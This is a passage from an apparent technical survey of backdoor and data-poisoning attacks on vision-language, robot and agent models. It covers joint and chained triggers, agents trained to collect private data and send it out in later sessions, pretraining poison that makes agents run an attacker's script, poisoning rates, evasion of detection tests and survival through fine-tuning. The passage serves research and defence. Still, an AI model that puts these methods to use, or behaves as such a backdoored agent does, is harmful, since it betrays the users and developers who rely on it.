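Across three pairs of triggers, two poisoning methods and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the text contribution was between 0.74 and 1.00, while the image contribution was between 0.004 and 0.14. The interaction was always negative, from −0.006 to −0.22.

The two triggers seem more redundant than conflicting, although Wang and colleagues describe combining them as slightly counterproductive. With the glasses and a 5% poisoning rate, when every poisoned example had both triggers, the image contribution was 0.106 and the interaction was −0.219. These values imply that the glasses alone raised the score by about 0.216 but changed it by only −0.003 when the trigger word was also present, because the word had already produced nearly the whole effect.

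Models could learn the image triggers when trained on them alone. The image triggers then worked in 61% to 78% of tests, compared with 99.6% for the word triggers in models trained only on those.

One result doesn't fit the simple account of crowding out. In one of the two poisoning methods, some poisoned examples had only the trigger word, some only the image trigger, and some both. A model that learned only the word would still get the image-only examples wrong, so it should have kept learning the image trigger. Yet with two of the three pairs, the image contribution never rose above 0.034. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that text gives training a stronger and more consistent direction, and that the model may discard fine details of the image. Training may also have stopped before the model could learn the harder trigger.

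### Reaching a text backdoor through a picture

Inputs other than the trigger used in training may also activate a backdoor. In many vision-language models, a connector converts an image's codes into the kind the language model uses for words. If the converted codes are close to those of a trigger word, the language model may respond as it would to the word itself.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), two of whom also co-wrote the diffusion study, call this "backdoor infection" in *Under the Skin*. They planted backdoors in 13 open vision-language models by fine-tuning them on text alone, which left the image encoder unchanged. They then tried to activate the backdoors through the image, with no trigger in the text.

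They measured how much of the text trigger's effect the image recovered. When the image raises the success rate, the score is

(success with image trigger − success with no trigger) / (success with text trigger − success with no trigger)

If the attacker's behaviour occurs 10% of the time with no trigger, 90% with the word and 50% with the altered image, the score is 0.5. Most scores across the 13 models and 16 combinations of trigger and behaviour were above zero, and several were above 1, meaning the image triggered the behaviour more often than the original word did. A score just above zero can mean a very small effect.

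The main tests appear to have put the trigger's codes directly among the picture's codes, which is easier than finding a real picture that produces them. Wang and colleagues also searched for small changes to photographs that would produce the codes, using 100 photographs on each of eight poisoned models. They succeeded for all 100 on one model, 83 on another, 48 on a third and four on each of two more. On the remaining three models, they found no changes that worked within the limit of 500 attempts.

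An attacker who can only poison training data could not do this. Poisoned text might be enough to plant the backdoor, but designing the picture requires the model's weights and knowledge of the original trigger. An attacker could get both by poisoning an open model's training data and downloading the finished model.

*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related attack that poisons the connector itself. The poisoning creates a region of malicious codes that an attacker can reach by altering other kinds of input.

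These attacks limit what we can conclude from testing one trigger with the other removed. In BackdoorVLM, the image patch usually didn't activate the backdoor without the trigger word, but that test used the same patch as in training. An image designed to imitate the word's codes might still activate the backdoor, and a filter that looks only for suspicious words could miss that image.

Wang and colleagues expect models to resist this better if picture and text codes stay separate and the language model receives picture information through dedicated connections called cross-attention. Their preliminary tests on one such model support that expectation. OpenVLA doesn't keep the codes separate, so robots may be similarly vulnerable, but the experiments covered only models that produce text.

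## Can a backdoor be made to require several conditions at once?

With a joint-condition trigger, the model takes the attacker's action only when every part of the trigger is present. Not all triggers with several parts work this way. DropVLA's combined trigger was a word and a mark, but the mark alone opened the gripper every time.

Attackers require several conditions mainly to keep the backdoor hidden. A user who happens to type the trigger word won't set it off unless the rest of the trigger is also present. The conditions can also include things other than words and images. AgentGhost, for instance, activates only when a certain kind of request is made during a certain state of the session.

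### The missing rows

A trigger made of a word and an image patch allows four kinds of input:

| Word | Patch | Behaviour the attacker wants | Present in ordinary poisoned data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Normal | Yes, as clean examples |
| Yes | No | Normal | No |
| No | Yes | Normal | No |
| Yes | Yes | Attacker's action | Yes, as poisoned examples |

Four rules fit the first and last rows perfectly: respond to the word, respond to the patch, respond to either, or respond only to both. All four give the same training loss, so the data don't determine whether one part is enough to trigger the backdoor. In practice, models tend to learn whichever part is easier.

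An attacker can make a backdoor require both a word in the text and a patch in the image by adding negative examples, which pair only one of the two with a normal response. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of examples with both parts, only the word and only the patch. The word then appears with the attacker's action only half the time, and so does the patch. A model that relies only on the word can do no better than give the attacker's action a probability of 50% whenever the word appears. Only a rule that requires both parts fits all the training data.

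A trigger with n parts has 2ⁿ − 2 partial combinations, so a two-part trigger has two and a three-part trigger has six. An attacker might not need examples of them all, because a model that behaves normally with any two parts out of three will probably also behave normally with one.

### Two keys in question-answering models

The idea comes from Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*. They attacked models that answer questions about pictures, using a word in the question and a small patch in the picture. When every poisoned example contained both, the models generally learned to respond to only one, usually the word. So Walmer and colleagues divided the poisoned data into the three equal groups described above.

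Negative examples help only if the model can detect both parts of the trigger. In these models, a fixed object detector processed the picture first and could distort the patch or miss it. Walmer and colleagues designed a patch that the detector would reliably pick up, and their attack then succeeded more than 98% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned. They assume the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim.

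*BackdoorVLM* includes a similar test on newer models. For every poisoned example, the researchers added one example with only the text part of the trigger and one with only the image part, both with normal answers. The table shows how often the attack worked with the text part alone and with both parts. The simple trigger is the rare word and randomly placed noise patch from the earlier removal test. The optimised trigger has a patch in a fixed corner, and the researchers tuned this patch so that pictures containing it get similar codes.

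| Behaviour | LLaVA, simple | LLaVA, optimised | Qwen, simple | Qwen, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 79.1% → 81.7% | 9.3% → 98.8% | 9.8% → 93.6% | 5.8% → 98.4% |
| Added sentence | 42.6% → 45.6% | 0.2% → 96.8% | 52.0% → 67.1% | 22.1% → 66.8% |
| Harmful request | 19.7% → 24.0% | 0.1% → 99.3% | 8.4% → 76.8% | 1.3% → 98.9% |
| Car becomes banana | 23.2% → 26.8% | 2.1% → 62.6% | 3.2% → 16.4% | 8.7% → 33.8% |
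| Mona Lisa | 45.9% → 49.6% | 26.8% → 77.8% | 8.8% → 84.7% | 0.2% → 92.7% |

With the simple trigger, LLaVA did not learn to require both parts. Adding the patch barely changed its behaviour, probably because it could not detect the patch reliably. A model that cannot detect the patch cannot tell examples with both parts from examples with only the word, and half of those examples train it to answer normally.

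The optimised trigger worked much better. After training without negative examples, its text part alone had made LLaVA refuse in 100% of tests, and its patch had seemed useless. Adding negative examples cut the text part's rate to 9.3%. LLaVA could evidently learn this patch, but the earlier training had not required it to.

The negative examples triple the amount of data the attacker has to supply. *BackdoorVLM* reports a poisoning rate of 1% because it counts only the examples with the attacker's answer. If the negative examples are included, the attacker supplies about 600 of 20,600 examples, or 2.9%.

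### A robot's starting pose

*State Backdoor* uses a single condition, the pose in which a robot arm starts its task. The researchers poisoned about ten of the 100 recordings for each task and tested five models on five tasks with a real arm. When the arm started in the trigger pose, it failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the model and task. The poisoned models' success rates from ordinary poses were at most 3.7 percentage points below those of unpoisoned models.

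The attacker aimed only to make the task fail. The results tables don't show how often an unpoisoned arm fails from the trigger pose, so the unusual starting pose itself may explain some of the failures. In simulation, the attack usually succeeded in 82% to 90% of trials. But on LIBERO's long tasks, two models failed less often with the trigger (46% and 43%) than without it (52% and 54%), so the backdoor apparently had no effect there.

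*State Backdoor* also supports the earlier explanation of why conventional poisoning failed in *BadVLA*, which paired its trigger with random movements. On one model, consistent wrong movements caused failure in about 90% of triggered trials, while random ones did so in 68% to 76% and also damaged ordinary performance.

### Adding conditions and an off switch

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* combines the robot's starting pose with a noise pattern in the camera image, a tag at the end of the instruction, or both. In the versions with a tag, a second tag switches the attack off, even if the rest of the trigger is present. The researchers poisoned 20% of the demonstrations for SmolVLA, a small robot model, and reproduced State Backdoor for comparison. Each cell gives the result for sorting cubes and then for a pick-and-place task.

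| Conditions required | Attack success | Unintended activation | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose only (State Backdoor) | 86%, 74% | Not given | 91%, 82% |
| Pose and pattern | 79%, 43% | 0%, 46% | 87%, 85% |
| Pose and tag | 67%, 66% | 0%, 0% | 91%, 86% |
| Pose, pattern and tag | 71%, 63% | 0%, 0% | 90%, 83% |

An unintended activation is a case where the model predicted the attacker's movement even though part of the trigger was missing or the off switch was present. On the pick-and-place task, the pose-and-pattern version activated unintentionally about as often as it responded to the full trigger, so it had not learned to require both the pose and the pattern. Its success rate on this task was also erratic, falling to 15% at a poisoning rate of 15% and reaching 80% at a poisoning rate of 30%.

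The second tag worked well as an off switch. When it was present, the model never predicted the attacker's movement, and its predictions were close to normal in 86% to 95% of tests.

Someone testing the robot might well notice something wrong despite the other zeros. In the pose-and-tag version, the training data never showed the trigger pose without a tag. When the researchers tested that case on the sorting task, the model never predicted the attacker's movement, but its prediction was close to normal only 24% of the time. Three unfamiliar tags in the same format also set off the attack in 10% to 48% of tests.

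The three-condition version never activated on any of the six partial combinations. However, according to the published method, the partial training examples left out the activation tag, even those labelled as containing text. If the tests left it out too, the results show that the tag is necessary but not that the pose and the pattern are.

All these success rates come from comparing the model's first predicted movement with the attacker's on 100 stored frames. The tests also kept giving the model the altered starting pose, although a real arm would soon move away from it. The demonstration on a physical robot was scripted and did not use a poisoned model.

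The researchers also tried the attacks on OpenVLA in LIBERO, and the attacks succeeded in 24% to 55% of tests. With the off switch present, the attacker's movement appeared in at most 3% of tests. OpenVLA doesn't take the arm's pose as an input, so the researchers wrote the pose into the instruction. The test therefore shows that text and image conditions can work together on a larger model, but it gives little evidence about conditions based on the arm's actual pose.

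In the versions with a tag, half of the poisoned demonstrations teach the off switch, so only about 10% of the data set teaches the attack. When the researchers cut the total poisoning rate from 20% to 10%, these versions succeeded in 43% to 57% of tests.

### Conditions spread over several steps

An agent that browses websites can encounter the parts of a trigger one after another. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained shopping agents to buy the most expensive item instead of the one the user wanted. The first trigger, a rare string in the user's request, makes the agent take a wrong action that leads to a page containing the second trigger. The second leads to the third in the same way.

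The order of the triggers matters, so the negative examples include chains with triggers in the wrong order as well as chains with a missing trigger. Both train the agent to go back and resume normal behaviour.

Across four text models, the attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of tests at each step. When only part of the chain was present, the models took a malicious action in at most 4% of tests. If the steps were independent, the attack would complete the whole chain about 92% of the time on the weakest model. For a model that also reads images, Qiu and colleagues report a third-step success rate of 100% in one table and 75% in another.

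Llama 3.1 sometimes avoided the malicious action without recovering. When it saw the first and third triggers but not the second, it went back as intended in only 57% of tests.

*Chain-of-Trigger* emphasises that the backdoor can improve performance on clean tasks. It did so for two models already trained on the shopping site. With the backdoor, one completed 68% of clean tasks, compared with 56% after clean fine-tuning, and the other completed 80%, compared with 78%. The two general-purpose models did worse with the backdoor, completing 3% instead of 6% and 10% instead of 18%. The attacker in these experiments controls the whole training process.

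### Conditions spread over sessions

A backdoored agent with persistent memory can also wait days between steps of an attack. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect private information in a session with file access and send it out in a later session with network access. The attacker supplies the trigger once, and the agent then records its progress in memory, which the software loads at the start of every session.

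They describe the attack as a Mealy machine, a system whose current state and input together determine its next state and output:

(state, conditions) → (next state, action)

For example, if the agent has collected the information but has no network access, the state stays the same and the agent waits. Dai and colleagues wrote separate single-session training examples for each transition, then trained one model on all of them. The table gives the range across four models, except for the last row, which covers two models in OpenClaw, a widely used program for running agents.

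| Attack | Whole attack carried out correctly | Any attack step without the trigger | Final step without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect, wait and send | 71.7% to 94.7% | 0% to 7.3% | 0% to 0.7% |
| Choose between two ways to collect | 74% to 99% | 0% to 12% | 0% to 3% |
| Check the information and collect again if it is out of date | 26% to 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Act after seeing three conditions in any order | 97% to 100% | 0% to 2% | 0% to 2% |
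| Collect, wait and send, in OpenClaw | 85% | 3% to 10% | 2% to 4% |

With the collect-wait-send backdoor, the models' accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by less than one percentage point. On a shopping benchmark, three models improved, while Llama 3.1's score fell from 55 to 42.

These attacks need far more data than a contributor to a shared data set could plausibly supply. In the first one, 800 of the 1,000 training examples were attack examples, and 300 of those taught the agent to wait. When Dai and colleagues replaced the examples for one active step with harmless ones, that step failed in every test. In their scenario, the attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it for others to download.

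The number of training examples needed can rise quickly with the number of conditions. For the attack triggered by three conditions in any order, the researchers wrote 50 examples for every way of adding a new condition to those already seen. There are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ such ways for n conditions, so three conditions need 600 examples and five would need 4,000. A model might generalise from fewer, but the researchers did not test this.

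### Accidental activation and testing

Walmer and colleagues argue that ordinary inputs will rarely set off a dual-key backdoor by accident. If one input in 1,000 happens to contain the trigger word, one in 1,000 happens to contain something like the trigger patch, and the two are unrelated, only one in a million contains both. This argument assumes that the model has learned to require both parts. It also leaves out mistakes that involve no trigger, like those in Dai and colleagues' tests.

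The argument applies poorly to *Chain-of-Trigger*, where the first string is enough to cause the first wrong action. That action leads the agent to the page with the next trigger. The attack is therefore about as likely to start by accident as an ordinary one-word backdoor.

A backdoor that requires several conditions at once is harder to find by testing and less likely to be triggered by accident, because testers and ordinary users are both less likely to hit on the right combination than on a single trigger. Someone with 1,000 suspicious words and 1,000 suspicious image patches can test them separately in 2,000 trials, but testing every pair of a word and a patch takes a million.

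*TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on the question-answering models released by Walmer and colleagues. It tested detection methods that search for an input that reliably makes a model give one particular answer. Each method's score is the probability that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One method that searches only for image triggers scored at least 0.98 on backdoors with only an image trigger, but 0.48 on dual-key backdoors.

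Searching for the text and image parts together raised the dual-key score to 0.92, so requiring both conditions defeats some tests but does not make a backdoor undetectable. However, the search involved trying each possible answer from a fixed list, and this approach would be much harder to use on an agent whose target is a long series of actions.

If a backdoor's steps are spread over several sessions, a tester who clears the agent's memory after each session will never see the final step, however many sessions they run. But the attack stores its progress and the stolen information in that memory, where someone could find them.

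## How much poisoned data is needed, and does later training remove the effect?

Studies usually report poisoned data as a share of the training set, but an attacker who contributes to someone else's data has to supply a number of examples. To reach a poisoning rate of α in a data set with N clean examples, the attacker needs

M = αN / (1 − α)

poisoned ones. A rate of 10% meant five recordings in the tests on industrial arms and about 6,500 screenshots in VisualTrap.

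Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more depends partly on how the developer trains. If the developer makes E passes through data containing M poisoned examples, the model sees poisoned examples E × M times, however many clean examples there are. If the developer trains for a fixed number of steps S, with B examples in each, and a share α of the data is poisoned, the model sees poisoned examples about S × B × α times. In that case, doubling the clean data roughly halves the model's exposure to the poison.

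The amount of poisoned data needed also depends on the trigger. As in the toy case, clean examples contradict the backdoor only if they contain the trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary word, the number of such examples grows with the data set, so the attacker has to add more poisoned examples.

| Attack | Share | Number | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DropVLA, mark in the image | 0.31% | 1 or 2 of 432 episodes | Gripper opened in 98.7% of trials |
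| *!Imperio, smolVLA* | 0.93% | 3 of 323 episodes | Robot failed in every trial |
| Huang and colleagues, controlling the training | 1% | 5 of 500 demonstrations | Robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web agent | 1% | 454 of about 45,000 examples | Agent leaked data in 99.1% of tests |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer-service agent | 2.4% | 100 of 4,100 traces | Agent leaked data in 97% of tests |
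| Zhang and colleagues, industrial arms | 10% | 5 episodes | Attack worked in 36 of 40 trials |
| Ye and colleagues, VisualTrap | 10% | About 6,500 of 65,000 examples | Model pointed to the patch in 94% to 95% of tests |

Neither the share nor the number of poisoned examples predicts success by itself, because the planted behaviours differ so much. Boisvert and colleagues say they extend to agents a concurrent study's finding that a small number of poisoned documents is enough to backdoor a language model. They show that a few hundred examples can be enough for an agent. But they used only one size of data set for each agent, so the results don't show whether the number needed stays the same as the data grow.

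### Three episodes of moving a Lego brick

The smolVLA experiment tested very small amounts of poisoned data on a physical robot. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 320 clean recordings of an inexpensive arm placing a Lego brick on a black square. They then trained three copies further, with zero, one or three poisoned recordings added. They made the poisoned recordings by editing existing ones, so an attacker wouldn't need a robot.

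Without the trigger word, all three models placed the brick in about half of their attempts. With it, the success rate fell to 6.7% with one poisoned episode in the training data and to zero with three. Each of these rates comes from 90 trials. In training, the trigger word appeared only at the start of the instruction, but it also worked in the middle or at the end.

A single poisoned episode had less effect than the drop in success rate from 50% to 6.7% suggests. The trigger word also lowered the success rate of the model trained without poisoned data, to 27.8%, so about half of the drop occurred without any poisoning.

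The researchers also compared the models' predicted movements with held-out recordings of the task, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. With one poisoned episode, the score stayed at 0.94 when the trigger word was present, so the model had become clumsier but hadn't learned to move to the attacker's chosen position. Three episodes were enough to plant the backdoor. The score fell to 0.17, and the arm moved to that position.

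Each condition used only one trained model, which is a limitation. At the same 0.31% poisoning rate as the single-episode test, DropVLA's trigger word worked in one training run and failed in two.

*!Imperio, smolVLA* connects this result to LeRobot, an open robotics platform. Developers train base models on recordings shared there, but nobody guarantees that every contributor is honest. The community collection contained 481 data sets with about 22,900 episodes, so an attacker would have to contribute about 230 episodes to reach a poisoning rate of 1%. The researchers argue that this takes so little effort that developers should treat the origin of their data as a central security concern.

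That projection assumes that the effect depends on the share of episodes that are poisoned. If it depends on the number instead, three episodes might be enough, but the researchers leave this open. The collection also covers many tasks, so a few poisoned episodes from one arm might teach the model to respond to the trigger only in that setting.

### More poison does not always help

Li and colleagues trained BackdoorVLA at three poisoning rates. The table shows how often each model carried out the attacker's sequence of movements, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

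| Model | 2% | 4% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 61.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| SpatialVLA | 51.1% | 51.6% | 62.7% |
| π0-fast | 28.1% | 43.2% | 41.4% |

The paper concludes that success tends to increase with the poisoning rate. That holds from 2% to 4%, where success rose in nine of the 12 combinations of model and suite. From 4% to 10%, it rose in five, fell in six and stayed the same in one.

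More poison helped most clearly for OpenVLA on long tasks, where the success rate rose from 7.8% to 19.2% and then 49.4%. But for π0-fast on the spatial suite, the rate rose from 44.4% to 82.2% and then fell to 41.1%. It's hard to see why extra poison would halve the success rate, so differences between training runs probably explain much of the drop.

The number of poisoned examples for each behaviour may also explain some of the noise. BackdoorVLA has a separate target sequence for each of the ten tasks in a suite. If Li and colleagues started from LIBERO's usual 50 demonstrations per task, the three rates would give about one, two and five poisoned demonstrations of each sequence. But in the smolVLA experiment, every poisoned episode taught the same fixed position.

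### What control of training adds to five demonstrations

With five poisoned demonstrations out of 500, Huang and colleagues made OpenVLA-OFT complete the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials on the spatial suite. With the same number of poisoned demonstrations, the success rate was 7.6% for GoBA and 14.8% for BackdoorVLA. But Huang and colleagues' attacker also controls the training, which an ordinary contributor of five demonstrations would not.

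The comparison also favours their method because they started from a model that had already trained on clean LIBERO data, whereas the two older attacks started from the general OpenVLA weights.

They tested the effect of tuning the trigger object's texture, size and position separately from the effect of the special training, which keeps the clean examples from overwriting the backdoor.

| Trigger object | Training | Attacker's task completed | Ordinary task completed |
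|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | Special | 20.4% | 95.2% |
| Tuned | Clean and poisoned examples mixed | 68.8% | 89.2% |
| Tuned | Special | 86.4% | 95.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the trigger object. Tuning it requires a copy of the model but not control of the victim's training, so a contributor who guessed which open model the victim would use might do much better than 15%. But 68.8% is probably too high for that attacker, because Huang and colleagues tuned the object on the same model they then trained, and the mixed training may still have included extra loss terms that a contributor could not add.

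GoBA's success seems to depend heavily on the amount of poisoned data. In its original tests on π0, the attack succeeded in 97.0% of trials at a 10% poisoning rate. When Huang and colleagues ran it at 1%, it succeeded in only 13.3%. They also used different objects and probably stricter scoring, so the amount of poison does not explain the whole gap.

### Why ordinary poisoning sometimes fails

In the failed poisoning tests in *BadVLA*, the robot completed none of its tasks even without the trigger, because the training had broken its normal behaviour. Too little poison cannot explain this, since the robot would then have carried on with its ordinary tasks and ignored the trigger. The tests therefore give no estimate of the minimum amount of poison needed. One of the two attacks tested also changed the loss, giving the poisoned examples half of the total weight.

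Liu and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT to make four specific mistakes when a trigger phrase appeared in the instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the gripper opened or closed near a point the attacker had chosen. The table gives the range of results across the four LIBERO suites.

| Mistake | Ordinary training, phrase present throughout | Ordinary training, phrase only at altered steps | With their extra loss term |
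|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the gripper too early | 0% to 23% | 21% to 57% | 88% to 99% |
| Grasps in the wrong place | 52% to 97% | 55% to 97% | 91% to 99% |
| Opens the gripper too early | 0% to 2% | 1% to 16% | 96% to 99% |
| Releases in the wrong place | 58% to 98% | 15% to 99% | 87% to 99% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results to what they call sparse action deviation. The phrase is present for the whole episode, but the attacker changes the actions in only a short stretch of it, just 23 actions in one example. At every other step the phrase appears with the normal action, which trains the model to ignore the phrase.

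If this explanation is right, adding more poisoned episodes of the same kind would help little, because each would add a few altered steps and many unaltered ones, leaving the proportion unchanged.

But the proportion doesn't fully explain the result, because the gripper still rarely opened early when the phrase appeared only at the altered steps, which removed that problem. The model also matters. On π0.5, ordinary training with the phrase present throughout made the gripper close early in 92% to 98% of tests and open early in 96% to 100%.

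DropVLA succeeded with one or two episodes partly because its task was easier. Its mark appeared only when the gripper had to open, and the gripper did not have to open at a chosen place.

### Poisoning web text before the agent exists

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly web pages. Developers then train it to follow instructions or use tools, which is called post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who can only put text on the web could plant a backdoor that lasts through both stages.

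Researchers trained three Qwen3-architecture models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data to act as agents that write terminal commands. The backdoor makes the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers: an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which a user might well type, and a rare string that an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. They report an attack success rate of about 92% for the largest model, but they count a request as a success if any of 32 sampled responses contains the attacker's command.

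| Model size | File path, any of 32 responses | File path, each response | Rare string, any of 32 responses | Rare string, each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

A single response from the largest model therefore contained the command about half the time. The any-of-32 measure is reasonable for an attacker who expects the agent to meet the trigger repeatedly, but it assumes that the same request gets many tries. For the rare string, a uniform 1.8% chance per response would give

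1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

for at least one success in 32. The measured rate was only 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of requests.

The tests don't clearly show that file paths make better triggers, because the requests differed in task as well as trigger. Requests with a file path asked the agent to set something up, and downloading a script is a natural way to do that. Requests with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. The tests without a trigger for the file-path models used ordinary terminal tasks, on which the models never produced the attacker's command. A better control would have been the same set-up requests with a neutral path.

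The format of the poison made a large difference. The results above come from ordinary-looking documents that state the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. When the poison instead consisted of example conversations, the any-of-32 rate for the largest model with a file path was 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a learned pattern of conversation but does not overwrite a learned "fact".

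### Is there a constant number?

The 0.1% share corresponds to about 500,000 documents. In 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reached a much more worrying conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. *!Imperio, smolVLA* quotes them as finding that 250 poisoned samples were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the same 250 samples made up a much smaller share of their training data.

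The backdoor from Hu and colleagues needed far more poisoned documents. They trained five models with 250 each, and none produced the attacker's command after post-training. Among models trained with 2,500, the highest rate was 1.4% of requests, again counting a request if any of 32 responses contained the command. Three other models trained with 2,500 scored 0.1% or less.

The two findings are compatible because the planted behaviours differ. Souly and colleagues' main backdoor made the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger. Hu and colleagues' agent had to reproduce a specific command, including the attacker's address, after post-training had taught it a new format.

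A larger constant number of poisoned documents might still be enough for this kind of command, but the results are too noisy to tell. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the any-of-32 rate was 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter one, which also had two and a half times as much training text. Each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of the largest model at the full 0.1% poisoning rate varied from 3.8% to 20.0%.

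### What the text results imply for mixed inputs

Neither study trained a model on images or robot movements. Developers of screen agents and robot models usually start from a language model that someone else pretrained, so poisoned web text could in principle plant a backdoor with a text trigger before they add any images. The studies did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the later training on images and actions.

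Text alone cannot teach a model to recognise a mark in a camera image or an object on a table. The number of poisoned examples needed for a trigger word may also be a poor guide to the number needed for a visual trigger, since the two differed greatly even within single experiments. A backdoor that requires both triggers together needs more examples still, including some with only the word and some with only the visual trigger.

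The planted behaviour also differs. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed piece of text and caution that they did not test commands that adapt to the situation. Their findings may still apply to an agent that types commands or taps a fixed button. But a robot has to move differently each time an object is in a new place, and ordinary web text contains no examples of the movement codes robots use.

The counts of three robot episodes and 250 documents also cannot be compared directly, because the units differ. One episode contains many images and actions, and fine-tuning usually passes through it many times. Hu and colleagues made one pass through their web text, so the model saw each poisoned document once.

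### Why clean training often leaves a backdoor in place

Clean data normally contain no trigger, so the loss on them doesn't depend on how the model responds to the trigger. Further training on clean data therefore doesn't directly train the backdoor away, but it can still weaken the backdoor by changing the parameters that the backdoor depends on.

In the pretraining experiment, clean post-training removed almost none of the backdoor's effect. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's any-of-32 rate was 92.0% after it learned from example responses, 91.3% after training on preferences between responses, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. This backdoor was less effective before post-training, when the average was only 30.2%, probably because the model hadn't yet learned to respond in the agent's format.

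Hu and colleagues used only about 150,000 examples and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks in post-training, and their models were tiny by current standards. They also did not test the stage of training on high-quality data that many developers add between pretraining and post-training.

Huang and colleagues continued training their backdoored robot-control model, OpenVLA-OFT, on clean demonstrations. The attacker's task succeeded in 86.4% of trials before this training, 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so the robot had become somewhat worse at both kinds of task.

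Longer training can weaken a backdoor even while the poisoned examples remain in the data. Li and colleagues found that BackdoorVLA's success rose with training and then declined. They suggest that long training makes the model rely more on the clean data. Alternatively, the model may memorise the few poisoned recordings too exactly and then fail when the objects are in slightly different places.

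BackdoorVLA uses 50,000 training steps for OpenVLA, 70,000 for SpatialVLA and 5,000 for π0-fast. These numbers were chosen because the attack worked well with a reasonable amount of training. An attacker who supplied only data could not choose the number of steps, so BackdoorVLA's reported success rates may be higher than such an attacker should expect.

### A backdoor designed to survive

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from GoBA's, presents INFUSE, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. The attacker controls a base robot model before release but cannot influence what users do with it later.

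INFUSE first fine-tunes a clean model on several tasks and measures how much each part changes. In OpenVLA-OFT, the vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the robot's joint positions. The attacker then trains only the stable parts on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations. When users later fine-tune the model, most of the change happens in the other parts.

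The poisoned demonstrations teach movements chosen by the attacker, but the success score doesn't check whether the robot makes them. It only compares how often the backdoored model and a normal one complete their ordinary tasks:

score = (1 − triggered success / normal triggered success) × (clean success / normal clean success)

After clean fine-tuning on the four LIBERO suites, the average scores were as follows.

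| Attack on the base model | Score after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| INFUSE, stable parts only | 95.3% |
| The same poison, whole model | 42.2% |
| BadVLA | 31.7% |
| The same poison, only the parts that change most | 10.8% |
| Ordinary poisoning with an image patch | 7.8% |

The lower attack scores partly measure general damage to the model. When Zhou and colleagues poisoned only the parts that change most, the robot completed 76.0% of its tasks in the object suite without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger evidently did nothing, but the attack still scored 15.3% because the model had become worse overall. This hardly affects INFUSE's own result, since its robots completed 92% to 98% of tasks without the trigger and at most 5.4% with it.

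INFUSE scored 79.8% on a real robot arm, but even an unpoisoned model completed only 29.3% of the tasks on that arm. The backdoored model completed 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it.

Zhou and colleagues' result for BadVLA contradicts the original paper. *BadVLA* reports that the attack still scored between 71% and 100% after the researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model on a different LIBERO suite. The model's vision part holds the backdoor. If the researchers froze that part during this fine-tuning, as they did in BadVLA's second training stage, they would have protected the backdoor, and an ordinary user might not do the same. The two teams also planted their backdoors using different tasks, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

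Ordinary poisoning held up poorly against clean fine-tuning in the INFUSE comparison, but other simple backdoors have lasted through it, including VisualTrap and those in the poisoned base models from Boisvert and colleagues. The fine-tuned agents in those two cases still produced text, such as a command or a pair of coordinates. OpenVLA-OFT produces movements with a separate component that changes heavily during fine-tuning, which may be why it loses ordinary backdoors more easily.

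## Can poisoned examples be found in the training data?

Developers can screen data before training on them. A filter scores each example for how suspicious it looks, then removes the ones with the highest scores. Some filters flag outliers in a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from each input. Others flag images and text that don't match, such as a photograph of a car captioned "banana". Still others train a model on the suspect data and flag examples that it learns unusually quickly or attends to in an unusual way.

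A filter's recall is the share of poisoned examples it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean examples it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

### Rare poison and false alarms

A filter can have high recall and few false alarms and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, and a filter has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 95 poisoned examples and 999 clean ones, so under 9% of its flags are right. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and poisoning rate α,

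precision = rα / (rα + f(1 − α))

For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

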